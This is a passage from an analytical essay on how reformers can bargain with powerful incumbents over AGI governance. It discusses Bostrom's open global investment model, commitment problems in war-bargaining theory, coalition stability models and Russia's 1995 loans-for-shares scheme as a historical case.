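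Reformers have to offer this insurance early, like the compensation that could have won over Fernandez and Rodrik's uncertain voters, because an actor who already expects to win has little reason to give anything up for it. As the likely winners become clearer, the insurance argument stops persuading the incumbents whose agreement matters most, and reformers have to argue instead from the harm that conflict would cause.

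Bostrom and colleagues pair continuity with an aim they call epsilon-magnanimity, after the Greek letter mathematicians use for a very small quantity. A poor state that gives 0.1 per cent of its output to foreigners makes little difference to them, but an extremely rich state that gives the same percentage might provide everyone in the world with an excellent life. In a very rich world, how generous the powerful are on average therefore matters less than whether they are generous at all. One way to ensure some generosity is for many actors with different values to keep some influence over the future. Another is for at least one extremely powerful actor to be slightly generous. Giving many actors a stake serves the first approach, which is safer because it does not depend on the character of a single winner.

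### Open global investment

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes a way to distribute such stakes. One or more companies would develop AGI under government regulation, and people and governments worldwide could buy shares in them. Bostrom describes the single-company version in most detail but does not choose between one company and several.

In that version, a publicly traded American company has three classes of shares. All pay a share of the profits, but they carry 1, 10 and 1,000 votes respectively, numbers Bostrom offers only as an illustration. Anyone in the world might buy the first class. The company might sell the other two only to citizens of countries that agree to a framework for responsible AI, and might give some of the 1,000-vote shares to its founders. Rival governments and their citizens could invest too, perhaps up to 20 per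 cent for any one country. Ideally, charities that work for humanity as a whole would also own a significant part.

The American government could help this company gain a large lead by subsidising it, restricting its competitors' access to advanced chips, or letting it buy competitors without antitrust action. The government could still forbid unsafe products and stop the development of more advanced models until the company met certain standards. In return for investors' money and trust, it would promise not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares.

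Investors would naturally wonder whether a government would keep these promises once the company became extremely valuable. Bostrom suggests several protections that would make it harder to break them:

- Companies abroad could hold some of the intellectual property.
- The company could build data centres in several countries, which could seize them if the United States broke its word.
- Governments could write investors' rights into treaties.
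- Data centres could be set to run only while enough of a group of foreign governments kept sending them coded messages. No single government could stop them, but two-thirds of the group acting together could.

Bostrom's other protection is political. American arms manufacturers guard against government interference by lobbying, hiring former officials and placing factories in important electoral districts. An AGI company would be in a weaker position because it would employ few people for its size, many voters might blame it for their lost jobs, and its profits would be a tempting target. Bostrom thinks it would therefore need support from political and economic elites, who would have a personal reason to oppose its seizure if they owned shares. He compares this to multinational companies bringing in prominent local families as co-investors when they build expensive infrastructure in countries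 where the law is unreliable.

Giving power-holders shares could help with the problem that Acemoglu and Robinson saw in paying a ruler to permit a new technology: he cannot enforce the promise of payment once he has lost office. A minister who owns shares keeps them after leaving the government, and courts protect his claim, so he does not have to rely on his successors' gratitude. The value of the shares therefore depends on how durable property rights are.

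Shares might also persuade rival states to race less hard, since they would profit even if an American company built AGI first. Bostrom accepts that present opportunities to invest are not nearly enough to make America's rivals give up their own projects. The United States might refuse to sell them its most capable systems, leaving them with dividends but militarily behind. They might therefore build their own AGI even if they trusted every American promise. Bostrom replies that rivals would have even more reason to race against a closed company or an American government project, and that investment might at least make their own efforts smaller or less urgent. In terms of the earlier calculation, a stake increases the peaceful share but does not guarantee that rivals would receive it.

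Much of the model's appeal is that incumbents might accept it. Bostrom compares it with three alternatives: a national project like the one that built the atomic bomb, an international laboratory like CERN (the European centre for particle physics), and a consortium like Intelsat, through which governments jointly owned a satellite network. All three would need large amounts of public money, and he expects current AI companies and their investors to like them less. The two international alternatives would also need agreements that could take years to negotiate, and it would be hard to keep an international laboratory's discoveries secret.

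When Bostrom wrote in June 2025, investors could already buy shares in Alphabet and Meta, although a few people held the controlling stakes. Large institutions in friendly countries could probably also invest in private companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Bostrom therefore thinks his model may be most useful as a reason to reject moves away from it, above all nationalisation.

### Would shareholders be less equal than citizens?

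By Bostrom's estimate, an American government project would be more unequal than a company, even though citizens have equal votes and shareholders do not, because it would exclude the 95.8 per cent of people who do not live in the United States. He puts the Gini coefficient, where a higher figure means more inequality, at 0.96 for an American national project and about 0.90 to 0.92 for stock ownership worldwide.

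The second figure is easy to check. If a fraction of the world's people own equal shares of something and everyone else owns none, the Gini coefficient is 1 minus that fraction. Americans are 4.2 per cent of the world's population, which gives 0.958. The first figure is Bostrom's rough estimate. He starts from a published coefficient of 0.889 for all wealth and raises it slightly, because financial assets are more concentrated than other wealth. In the United States, for example, the richest 1 per cent own 54 per cent of listed shares and about 35 per cent of all wealth.

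Even if both figures are right, the ranking depends on the measure. The national project leaves more people with nothing, but the company gives a larger share to those at the very top. The richest 1 per cent of people own almost half of the world's wealth, and presumably at least as large a share of its stocks. If Americans owned a national project equally, any 1 per cent of the world's people would hold at most 24 per cent of it.

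The comparison would also change if the United States shared its project with allies. A project owned equally by 10 per cent of the world's population would have a coefficient of 0.90, which equals Bostrom's lowest estimate for stock ownership. His figures therefore count against a purely American project but not against public ownership by a larger group of countries.

Bostrom has grounds for thinking his estimate is too favorable to the national project. It assumes that all Americans would have an equal say, whereas only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the atomic bomb project, and Harry Truman did not learn of it until he became president. Bostrom also notes that governments around the world would tax shareholders' gains and spend the money on people without shares. But a national project could also share its profits with foreigners, and his figure of 0.96 assumes it would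 share none.

The figure for stocks may understate how concentrated ownership and control of the company are. It covers shares in general, and founders and early investors may own far more of an AGI company than of the stock market as a whole. It also measures ownership rather than votes. If 99 out of every 100 shares carry one vote each and the remaining share carries 1,000, the owner of that one share receives 1 per cent of the profits and has 91 per cent of the votes.

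### Shares without control

Shareholders could thus grow rich from a company whose decisions they cannot influence. This may not matter to someone who only wants income, but reformers usually want a say in how safe the technology is and what people use it for. Bostrom agrees that votes should be widely spread as well as profits, but he adds that shareholders would not be the only check on the company. The host government could block a dangerous system and the company could decline to build one, while a national project would have only the government's veto. Other governments could regulate the company's products within their own borders, and they could sue in American courts if it had a legal duty to benefit the public and neglected it.

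These checks work best when the company and the government disagree. If they wanted the same thing, such as military superiority over China, neither veto would help a foreign shareholder. Bostrom also expects that the faster AI develops, the more will depend on the judgement of a few people in key positions, because regulators will not have time to write rules.

A company's formal structure may also constrain it less than its founders intended. *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, predicts that the unchecked power of other stakeholders will cause OpenAI and Anthropic to drift towards maximising profit, even though both have tried to limit what shareholders can demand. If that is correct, a charity that bought voting shares to hold a company to its mission might fail even if it won the votes.

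### People who want to come first

Growth cannot raise everyone's rank, so people who care about status may keep competing however rich it makes them. Drexler replies that everyone can have a high standard of living even if large differences in wealth remain. He admits that this does not address people who want power over others.

Bostrom also accepts that abundance will not satisfy such preferences, and he uses them to argue for shares. He says that a shareholding that rises in value might reassure an ambitious person during the transition, while a distant promise of plenty will not. This is his answer to people who expect AI to create so much wealth that even a tiny fraction would meet all their needs, and who might therefore see no use for a stake.

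Giving an incumbent a stake may work if he wants to keep his position, because a plan can preserve the existing ranking. It is less likely to work between two actors who both want to be first. If the United States and China each care mainly about being ahead of the other, no division of shares satisfies both, however large the total.

Someone who feels no envy may still have reason to care how rich other people are, because growth cannot produce more houses on a particular street or more seats in a parliament. People who want such things have to outbid or outvote their neighbours. The premise that most wants can be fully satisfied is plausible for food, health and comfort, but powerful people may already have as much of these as they want. They are more likely to still be competing for influence, where the premise is weakest.

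### People with nothing to invest

Most people in poor countries could not afford to buy a meaningful number of shares. Bostrom concedes that each of them would have very little influence, but argues that they would probably have even less under an American national project or a privately held company. Governments, pension funds, religious organisations and charities could buy shares on their behalf. A company that feared public anger would also have a commercial reason to offer some of its products free or at cost.

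Bostrom then considers whether anyone would need shares if AI eventually gave people access to resources in space. If one slightly generous person owned 1,000 galaxies and gave away 0.1 per cent, everyone alive today could have about ten solar systems. He does not rely on this. Such wealth may never materialise, and people who are generous now may behave differently after such a change. Fairness is also a question, since people who own nothing would share the risks of AGI without having agreed to the deal.

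The reply that the alternatives are worse for the poor is reasonable if the alternatives are the ones on Bostrom's list. But a government could also require a block of shares in return for its support and distribute them to people who have none. Bostrom would like some shares to go to public funds, perhaps even one under the United Nations. His model would permit such a distribution but does not require it, and existing shareholders would have an obvious reason to resist.

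### Locking in today's owners

The proposal also rewards people who already own AI companies. *Open Global Investment* (Algon, 2025), a summary of the debate, reports the writer Wei Dai's objection that founders and early investors would receive an enormous windfall for work that he thinks made a catastrophe more likely. According to the summary, Bostrom replies that society does not currently tax people for increasing such risks, and that it might be bad to punish them afterwards for responding to the incentives they faced. He thinks praise and blame are better tools for this, but he would accept higher taxes on very large gains as long as the rates were not close to confiscatory.

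Critics worry more generally that a temporary arrangement would become permanent. The owners of the most valuable company in history could use its wealth to resist later reforms. Bostrom intends his model only for an intermediate stage, before full superintelligence, and expects people to understand better by then what kind of government they need, perhaps with superintelligent advice. But investors would still own their shares after that stage ended. The treaties, foreign data centres and well-connected shareholders that protect investors from a greedy government would also protect them from a democratic one that wanted to spread ownership more widely.

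Reformers could try to settle this in advance, for example by writing a future tax rate or a gradual transfer of voting rights into the original terms. Investors could then consider these terms when buying shares, and a later government would not have to break a promise to collect. The founders would have to agree while they still needed outside money or official help, because afterwards they would have little reason to.

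## Whether the stronger partner will keep the bargain

A founder who needs government help today might agree to give up most of his votes in ten years. If his company is the most powerful in the world by then, he will have good reason to refuse, and perhaps the means to get away with it. This is a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side will later be able to break it and will gain by doing so. It can also prevent the two sides from reaching a bargain at all, since a partner who expects betrayal may refuse to sign.

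### Bargains when power is shifting

The standard analysis comes from the study of war. War destroys things that the two sides could have divided, so there should be a peaceful division that both prefer. Political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives two main reasons why rational governments fight anyway. They hide their strength and resolve from each other to get better terms, and they sometimes cannot commit to keeping a deal.

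In his model of the second problem, a rising state and a declining state divide something valuable every year, with no court or police force over them. Suppose it is worth 1 a year and each side values next year's benefit at 90 per cent of this year's, so the whole stream is worth 10. War costs each side 2, and the winner keeps the stream for good. The declining state has a 70 per cent chance of winning a war this year, but only 20 per cent from next year on.

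If it attacks now, the declining state can expect 0.7 × 10 − 2 = 5, and the rising state can expect 1. A promise of 60 per cent every year would be worth 6 to the declining state and leave 4 for the other, so both would gain. But from next year the declining state could expect nothing from a war (0.2 × 10 − 2 = 0), and the rising state could demand everything. The most it can credibly offer is the whole of this year's benefit, which is worth only 1, so the declining state attacks. In general, it does so when

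δp₂ − p₁ > C(1 − δ)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning now and later, δ is the weight both sides give to next year (0.9 here), and C is what war costs the declining state.

The declining state in this example fears the terms it will have to accept in peace, not a later attack, and nobody is being deceitful or mistaken. Fearon thinks this kind of fear contributed to the First World War. German leaders were afraid of Russia's growing army, and Russia might have liked to promise that it would not press too hard in the Balkans, where it competed with Germany's ally Austria. But a stronger Russia would have been tempted to press harder whatever its original intentions, so the promise was not worth proposing. Fearon adds that the fear made Germany more willing to risk war but probably did not cause the war by itself.

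The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, finds the same mechanism in studies of coups, civil wars and wars between states. Bargaining breaks down when one side's power grows by more in a single round than the two sides save by not fighting. If both care a good deal about the future, and war would destroy a fraction *d* of what they are dividing, they fight when the probability of winning shifts by more than *d*/(1 − *d*). If war would destroy a fifth, a sudden shift of more than 25 percentage points is enough to cause one, but no shift is large enough if war would destroy half.

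Surprise has a similar effect, because a side that keeps talking gives the other a chance to strike first. Suppose again that war destroys a fifth of the total, and that whoever strikes first has a 60 per cent chance of winning. Each side then needs at least 48 per cent of the total to refrain from attacking, and both can have that. If striking first gives a 65 per cent chance, each needs 52 per cent, and no division satisfies both. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to states racing towards superintelligence, and concludes that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one of them reaches it.

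Reformers are often in the position of the declining state. An incumbent needs their expertise, votes or good name while the outcome is uncertain, and may need them much less afterwards. Reformers can rarely fight, but they can withhold their help or take it to a competitor, and they should do so early if they expect the incumbent to break its promise. Learning more about the character of the incumbent's leaders does not solve the problem, because even sincere leaders may have been replaced by the time the promise falls due.

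### A coalition of three

With three or more parties, each may have a reason to protect another. *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2006) models how a ruling group forms when nobody can make binding promises. Each member has a fixed amount of power, and a group's power is the sum of its members' power. Any group with more than half of the total can expel everyone else for good. The remaining members can then expel each other in the same way. When the expulsions stop, the survivors divide the proceeds in proportion to their power. Everyone foresees both the later expulsions and the final division.

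A coalition is self-enforcing if no subgroup able to take it over would gain by expelling the rest. Such a subgroup needs more than half of the coalition's power, and it must be self-enforcing too, because members who expected to be expelled next would refuse to join. Working out which coalitions hold therefore starts with the smallest. A single ruler is always safe, so a coalition of two unequal partners is never self-enforcing, because the stronger one has more than half of their joint power and can rule alone.

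Suppose two incumbents have powers of 5 and 4, and a group of reformers has a power of 2. The total is 11, so ruling takes more than 5.5. Neither incumbent has that much alone, but any two of the three do together.

| Plot | Plotters' shares at first | What happens next | Who refuses to join |
|---|---|---|---|
| The incumbents expel the reformers | 56% and 44% | The first incumbent expels the second | The second incumbent |
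| The first incumbent and the reformers expel the second | 71% and 29% | The first incumbent expels the reformers | The reformers |
| The second incumbent and the reformers expel the first | 67% and 33% | The second incumbent expels the reformers | The reformers |

So all three stay, with shares of 45, 36 and 18 per cent. The reformers keep their place because the second incumbent fears the first, so they don't depend on anyone's generosity. They would lose that place by allying with only one incumbent. If they helped the first incumbent remove the second, for example, their share would rise from 18 to 29 per cent, but the first would then discard them.

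This safety depends on the balance of power. If a new technology raises the first incumbent's power from 5 to anything above 6, that incumbent has more than half of the total and needs no partner. The same happens if the reformers' power falls below 1, because the first incumbent then outweighs the other two together. So if the reformers' skills become easy to replace, the second incumbent is in danger as well as the reformers.

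A newcomer can upset the balance too. Suppose a second group of reformers arrives with a power of 3. The second incumbent and the two reform groups now hold 9 of the 14 units of power, and none of the three outweighs the other two, so their coalition would hold. Each of them also gets a larger share than in any other coalition that would hold, so they expel the first incumbent. In an example from Acemoglu and colleagues, members with powers of 3, 4 and 5 expel a fourth who has 10, because he would dominate any smaller group he joined. He would do better if he could cut his power to 4.5, because he would then rule with the two weakest members, and they would expel the one with 5.

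An alliance's stability depends on how many members it has, even when they are about equally strong. Three near-equals can form a stable alliance, but four, five or six cannot, because some trio among them has a majority and would be stable without the others. An alliance of seven can be stable, since no trio has a majority and no group of four to six would last. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore expect three-person juntas to be more common than two-person ones.

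A rule that makes expulsion harder can hurt the weakest member. Suppose it takes 60 per cent of the power to expell someone. In a partnership of just the two incumbents, the first has only 56 per cent of their combined power, so it can no longer expel the second. The incumbents are now safe with each other, and since together they hold 82 per cent of the total, they expel the reformers. Other arrangements that help powerful partners trust one another, such as a treaty between two governments, might also make a third party dispensable.

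### Where real coalitions differ

Some evidence supports the assumption that members share according to their power. Acemoglu and colleagues cite studies showing that parties in coalition governments receive ministries roughly in proportion to their seats in parliament. There is also evidence that allies can be dangerous. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, cite an estimate that coups deposed 205 of 303 authoritarian rulers between 1945 and 2002. But they also describe research showing that many such regimes are balanced between factions that cannot defeat each other. These regimes are closer to the coalition of three than to rule by one man.

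In the model, an incumbent loses nothing by expelling a partner, but in reality it can lose a great deal. A company that dismisses its safety researchers may lose other staff and some of its customers' trust. If those losses outweigh the value of the researchers' share, the researchers are safe even without a second incumbent to protect them. But such losses also protect the incumbents from each other, so the reformers' safety depends on whether expelling them would do more damage than expelling one of their allies. If the first incumbent would lose too much by removing the second, the two can safely drop the reformers, just as they could under the 60 per cent rule.

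Real losers can also come back. A party that leaves a government can win the next election, and a dismissed executive can start a rival firm, so betrayal is riskier than in the model. But the second incumbent may not see that it will be expelled next. It may also misjudge its partner's strength, especially if most of that strength is in software that outsiders have not seen. And a group of reformers or an AI company may not act as one, so an incumbent who can win half of the reformers over by offering them jobs does not have to expel anyone.

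### When the odds are good enough

Reformers can rarely be sure of a partner, so they have to decide how much risk to accept. Suppose success on their own terms is worth 1 to them and failure is worth 0. Let *a* be their chance of success alone and *b* their chance with an incumbent's help. An alliance requires compromise, so its success is worth only *v* if the incumbent keeps the bargain, which it does with probability *k*, and *w* if the incumbent breaks it. The reformers should ally if

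*b*[*kv* + (1 − *k*)*w*] > *a*.

The table shows how large *k* must be when the reformers have a 15 per cent chance of succeeding alone and the compromise is worth 0.6. A broken bargain is no worse than failure in the middle column, but much worse in the last, perhaps because the reformers have helped someone dangerous into power.

| Chance of success with the incumbent | *k* needed if *w* = 0 | *k* needed if *w* = −0.5 |
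|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.68 |
| 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| 0.20 | No *k* is enough | No *k* is enough |

Reformers give up part of what they want when they form an alliance, so an alliance that only doubles their chance of success requires a very reliable partner. If it quadruples their chance, it can be worthwhile even with a fairly unreliable partner.

These quantities depend on one another. Help that an incumbent hardly needs, such as Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, does little harm but also brings little influence. Help that matters more can lower *k* by making the incumbent strong enough to do without its allies. In the coalition of three, *k* is roughly the chance that the first incumbent stays below 6 until the reformers have received what they bargained for. With *b* at 0.6, they could accept a 58 per cent risk that it reaches 6 first if betrayal does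 them no further harm, but only a 32 per cent risk if *w* is −0.5.

Reformers will learn little about *k* from assurances, since incumbents who intend to cheat will give the same ones as those who do not. Fearon makes this point about governments that announce their willingness to fight. Other governments learn from such an announcement only if a less determined government would have been unwilling to make it. A company that transfers some voting rights now gives better evidence of its intentions than one that promises to transfer them later. But the transfer is evidence of what the company wants today, and its position may change.

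### Ways to hold a partner to its word

Reformers can also try to raise *k* by designing the bargain to be harder or less profitable to break. One way is to exchange help and payment in stages, so that neither side ever has much to gain by cheating. Powell discusses a model by Fearon in which two states bargain over territory that provides military strength, so each concession makes the state that receives it more powerful. In this model, if small transfers of land change the balance of power only slightly, the two sides never fight, even though the state giving up land may face a series of further demands.

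The weaker side may still do badly, because the stronger side always demands just enough to make it indifferent between accepting and fighting. Suppose a state's chance of winning a war equals its share of the territory, and the other numbers are the same as in the earlier example. A state that starts with half the territory then gives up 2 percentage points a year for fifteen years. By then it has 20 per cent left and can expect nothing from a war, so it loses the rest at once. Fighting would never have left it better off. An incumbent could similarly weaken its side of a bargain a little at a time, with no single change serious enough to make the reformers leave.

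Stages also fail when something valuable cannot be split. Powell gives the example of a mountain pass that suddenly makes an attack much easier. In 1939 Stalin demanded a few tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the two countries fought a war that Fearon thinks both clearly wanted to avoid. A public endorsement or the only copy of valuable software is similarly hard to hand over in small portions. The prospect of future dealings also doesn't help when the first betrayal is final, because the victim cannot punish it later. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back.

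#### Sharing control of important assets

Several parties can hold assets that the incumbent needs, as in Bostrom's idea of data centres that foreign governments could jointly switch off. Requiring fewer governments for a shutdown makes it harder for the host country to block, but lets a smaller group extort the company. If any six out of nine can shut the data centres down, the host has to win over only four to prevent it, whereas if any three can, it has to win over seven.

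The governments also have to be willing to carry out the threat. By the time it matters, their hospitals and armies may depend on the company's systems, and they may own shares in the company that would become worthless if they acted. The company could also move its most important work to data centres at home and leave abroad only what it could do without. So the arrangement is strongest while computing power is scarce and hard to move.

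#### Rights under a shared law

Reformers could instead seek rights that the powerful also need for themselves. Foresight Institute's *Prefer Law To Values* quotes Robin Hanson on a future in which robots are vastly more capable than people. Hanson compares people in that future to retirees choosing a country to live in, who have few skills to offer and mostly need the inhabitants to respect their property. If the robots keep the peace among themselves with the same law that protects people's property, he thinks people could live comfortably on their savings for a long time, though not at the centre of events.

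Robots who robbed the humans would weaken a law that they rely on in their dealings with one another. This resembles the coalition of three, in which the second incumbent protects the reformers because it would otherwise be the next target. Bostrom's case for private shareholding also depends on existing property law, which he thinks may be more reliable than an institution invented for AGI. The same law protects the shareholders' other property, so they have a reason to uphold it.

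However, the powerful can often make an exception for one group without endangering themselves. Japan's government ended the samurai's hereditary stipends without abolishing private property. Robots could likewise have one law for each other and another for people. And if one robot, company or state defeats all the others, it no longer needs a law to keep the peace with equals. Hanson's argument therefore applies best to a world with many powerful actors, and gives little assurance against the first incumbent once its power has reached 7.

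Law also protects some promises much better than others. A court can order a company to pay a dividend, but it would struggle to make the company take a safety researcher's advice seriously. The comparison with retirement suits people who mainly want to keep an income, but reformers who want to influence what happens next are asking for more than that.

#### Outside enforcement

Fearon's gunslingers could live in peace if there were an effective sheriff. A government can play this role for companies, so reformers who bargain with an AI company may want the terms written into a statute or a licence. No comparable authority stands above a powerful government. Even a company's own government may be a poor enforcer if the two want the same thing. Any enforcer strong enough to discipline the first incumbent also has to be counted as a member of the coalition, and it too would be tempted to take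 over.

Enforcement also has to be fast enough. A lawsuit may take years, and a company whose power grows quickly in that time may be able to ignore a ruling in the reformers' favour.

Voters can enforce some promises without a court. Fearon notes that leaders can make an announcement more believable by risking political damage at home if it turns out to be false. Bostrom would like American leaders to repeat regularly that they will respect an AGI company's property and independence, and he thinks even informal pledges are better than nothing. Voters can enforce such pledges only while they notice a broken promise, care about it and can still remove the person who broke it.

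#### Leaving, and giving up strength

In Fearon's model, the declining state would not need to attack now if it could commit to fighting later rather than accepting worse terms. For reformers, the equivalent is a believable threat to leave. To make one, they need savings or another employer, and they need to take something with them that the incumbent would miss. The threat is stronger if another incumbent would welcome them. It is weak once they have written down everything they know, or if leaving would hurt them more than it would hurt their partner. They can usually leave only once, so an incumbent may not take the threat seriously over any single small breach.

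The stronger partner can also make its promises more believable by giving up some of its strength. In Fearon's model, a rising state may want to give away some sources of its new power to remove the other side's reason to attack. He interprets the old European practice of territorial compensation this way. Governments expected a state that had gained territory to let others make compensating gains, and some states did. An AI company could similarly give its partners computing power, votes or access to its best models. Sharing knowledge would not give up strength in the same way, because the company would still have the knowledge afterwards. A company that weakens itself may also fall behind a competitor that has made no promises, so it will be more willing to do this if its competitors do the same.

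### Bargaining early or late

The best time to agree on a bargain may be well before anyone has to carry it out. Suppose two companies each have resources of 1 and an even chance of building AGI first. The winner will have 100 and the loser will still have 1. If each doubling of resources is equally valuable to them, as in the earlier discussion of Drexler, each company's expected gain is 3.3 doublings. If they agree that the winner will pay the loser 20, the expected gain rises to 5.4, so both should sign. Once they know who has won, the winner gives up only about 0.3 doublings by paying, but it gets nothing in return. Any penalty that would take more than a fifth of its wealth should be enough to make it pay, but it won't pay without a penalty or some sense of obligation.

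The case for continuity as insurance rests on the same reasoning. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) uses it to challenge the common advice to delay lasting agreements until people know more and have had time to reflect. Forethought's summary of the argument, *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, adds that bargains made in shared ignorance tend to reflect mutual benefit, while later ones reflect bargaining power.

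Waiting has advantages too. *Carving up the future* warns that the groups in power may settle the long-term future quickly, relying on poor knowledge and outdated moral ideas, and that treaties and constitutions are hard to reverse. Early bargainers may also fail to foresee some outcomes, and they can't assign duties for those. For example, a promise of a fifth of a company's profits would be worth little if the company stopped selling its services and used its AI for its owners' benefit instead.

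Forethought proposes several safeguards for early deals: the parties should show that they understand the terms, be allowed to stake only a limited fraction of future resources, and be able to have a deal voided if it was clearly misconceived when they made it. The limit also makes cheating less attractive, because the winner owes less. The right to void a deal is more dangerous. The winner will be tempted to claim that the original terms were a mistake, and if it has influence over whoever decides, it can use the safeguard to escape the deal legally.

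So early bargains are easier to reach but harder to enforce, since more can change before the stronger partner has to deliver its side. Reformers can reduce this difficulty by asking for things they can receive early, such as votes, access to information, money, or shared control of important assets, which help them defend the rest of the bargain later. They can postpone questions that depend on unknown facts, such as how to divide the wealth from AGI, provided they will still have enough power to take part in the decision. The deadline for getting that power may come well before anyone builds AGI. In the coalition of three, it comes when the first incumbent's power passes 6, and the other two members may not notice until that incumbent stops consulting them.

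## How these alliances concentrate or disperse power

An alliance that both sides honour can still change the balance of power for everyone outside it. It can strengthen one incumbent against its rivals, as when a government lets a favoured AI company buy its competitors. It can entrench incumbents as a class, for example through a licensing rule that only existing companies can meet. Or it can preserve several centres of power where one would otherwise have dominated, as when small countries pool their money for a data centre that none could afford alone.

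Suppose three companies have 30, 20 and 10 per cent of the power over a technology and the public has the other 40. If an alliance changes the companies' shares to 45, 10 and 5, the strongest has gained at its rivals' expense and the public still has 40. If it changes them to 30, 30 and 20, the companies are more evenly matched, but the public's share has halved. Someone who looked only at competition between the companies would approve of this second change. An alliance that preserves several centres of power is harder to recognise, because the result has to be compared with what would have happened otherwise. For example, if the companies end up with 35, 20 and 10, the public has lost 5 points, but it may have avoided an outcome in which one company held 80.

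### Loans for shares

Reformers in Russia defended the notorious "loans for shares" deal by arguing that the alternative was worse. In 1995 the government was short of money, and President Boris Yeltsin seemed likely to lose the 1996 election to the Communist candidate, Gennady Zyuganov. The banker Vladimir Potanin proposed that businessmen lend the government money and hold shares in large state companies as security. If the government did not repay the loans by September 1996, the lenders could auction the shares and keep 30 per cent of any profit. The government never repaid, and the lenders usually sold the shares to themselves. Treisman (2010), in *"Loans for Shares" Revisited*, counts 12 companies and about $800 million in loans.

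Anatoly Chubais, who ran privatisation, needed the money because by September 1995 privatisation had raised about $36 million of the $1.9 billion expected from it in that year's budget, partly because parliament had banned the sale of shares in oil companies. The reformers also wanted rich supporters for Yeltsin's campaign, and they wanted to replace the "red directors", Soviet-era managers who were diverting assets and running up debts. Since the lenders could sell the shares only after the election, they stood to lose everything if Zyuganov won and cancelled the deals.

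The lenders largely ran the auctions. Winners were often front companies for the auctioneers and bid barely more than the starting price. Organisers disqualified some competitors on apparent technicalities, and more than once a disqualified bidder tore open his envelope to show an offer tens or hundreds of millions of dollars higher. The oil company Surgutneftegaz held its auction in a remote Siberian town whose airport closed that day, and the company's pension fund won.

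This table shows what buyers paid for the five largest stakes with known prices, and the stakes' stock market value, in millions of dollars.

| Company | Stake | Buyer | Price | Value in October 1995 | Value in August–September 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yukos (oil) | 45% | Mikhail Khodorkovsky | 160 | 291 | 298 |
| Sibneft (oil) | 51% | Boris Berezovsky | 107 | 128 | 230 |
| Norilsk Nickel | 38% | Potanin | 230 | 264 | 321 |
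| LUKoil (oil) | 5% | Its managers | 41 | 383 | 340 |
| Surgutneftegaz (oil) | 40% | Its managers | 88 | 288 | 795 |

The three outside businessmen paid 27 per cent less than the market price, based on 1995 values. Governments elsewhere have typically sold shares in state companies at a discount of about 34 per cent, so Treisman considers these prices fairly normal. But market prices are for small parcels of shares, and a stake of around half would usually be worth more per share because it brought a good chance of control. The rejected bids also suggest that honest auctions would have raised more.

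The buyers' later fortunes came much more from the rise in the companies' value than from the discount. By the end of 2003 Yukos had a market value of $32.8 billion, and 45 per cent of it was worth 92 times what Khodorkovsky had paid. If he had paid the full market price, he would still have made about 50 times his money. The purchase was also risky. At the end of 1999 the same share of Yukos was worth only $106 million, less than he had paid, and foreign investors had refused to join the original bids because they expected a Communist victory.

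#### Was the alternative worse?

Yeltsin won the run-off in July 1996 by about 54 per cent to 40. Yegor Gaidar, a former prime minister and fellow reformer, told PBS that the scheme's main motive was to keep the Communists from returning to power. He thought Zyuganov might have been unbeatable without it. Chubais had lost his government post in January, when Yeltsin was trying to placate voters, but he still backed Yeltsin's campaign. According to the Jamestown Foundation, he justified this by warning that some political forces wanted to confiscate private property. According to PBS's *Up for Debate*, the opposition economist Grigory Yavlinsky believed that the scheme entrenched "criminal capitalism" and that its defenders had perhaps exaggerated the danger on purpose.

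Even if a Communist victory would have been a disaster, the loans-for-shares scheme helped prevent one only if it changed what the businessmen did. Treisman doubts that it did, because they already had reason enough to fear communism. Vladimir Gusinsky won nothing in the auctions and still used his television network to support Yeltsin. But when officials talked openly in April 1996 about repaying the loans, leading businessmen called for compromise between the parties and met Zyuganov. If they meant this as a threat, their loyalty did depend on the shares.

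The election also cannot explain why the government let the lenders keep the shares afterwards. By then the danger had passed, and the five stakes in the table were worth nearly $2 billion. The government could have tried to raise $800 million, repaid the loans and resold the shares at a profit. Instead it left the shares with the lenders and made Potanin a deputy prime minister. Treisman guesses that Yeltsin was too ill, and the people around him too preoccupied, for another fight. In January, Euromoney's *The communist spectre* had already reported that nobody in Russia expected repayment.

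#### Who gained power

The scheme strengthened Yeltsin against the Communists and made a few bankers into industrialists. The reformers also intended the alliance partly as an attack on the incumbent red directors, but it did much less to dislodge them and left some of them richer or harder to remove. The managers of most of the 43 companies on the original list got their own companies removed from it. LUKoil's managers received a discount of $342 million, nearly twice what the three outside businessmen received between them. Surgutneftegaz's managers paid $200 million less than the 1995 market value, but the buyer also had to pay $227 million of the company's back taxes. They mainly gained a firmer hold on the company, which they bought with its pension fund's money.

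The bankers had less power than their reputation suggested. Berezovsky claimed in 1996 that he and six others controlled half the Russian economy. Treisman estimates that their main industrial companies produced about 6 per cent of national output, or perhaps 15 per cent on generous assumptions. Only three of the seven had won anything in the auctions. The bankers lost most of their disputes with the government over the next three years. Their companies also performed well. Between 1999 and 2003, oil output rose by 62 per cent at the companies sold to them, 46 per cent at those sold to red directors and 15 per cent at those the state kept.

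This evidence weakens the claim that the scheme ruined the economy, but it bears less on the scheme's political effects. Under Yeltsin's successor, Vladimir Putin, the state broke up Yukos, and businessmen from the security services took an interest in other successful companies. The owners could hardly expect the public to defend them, because it regarded them as thieves. The scheme may therefore have concentrated power in the state, which neither the reformers nor the bankers wanted.

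### Winners who stop reform halfway

The political scientist Joel Hellman argued in *Winners Take All* (1998) that in post-communist countries, the people who gained early from reform were often a greater obstacle to it than the people it hurt, whose opposition reformers usually expect. Suppose a government allows oil exports but holds the domestic price at $20 a tonne when the world price is $100. Anyone who can buy at home and sell abroad makes $80 a tonne before costs. These traders would lose that profit if the government freed prices too, so they want reform to stop where it is, and they can afford to lobby for that.

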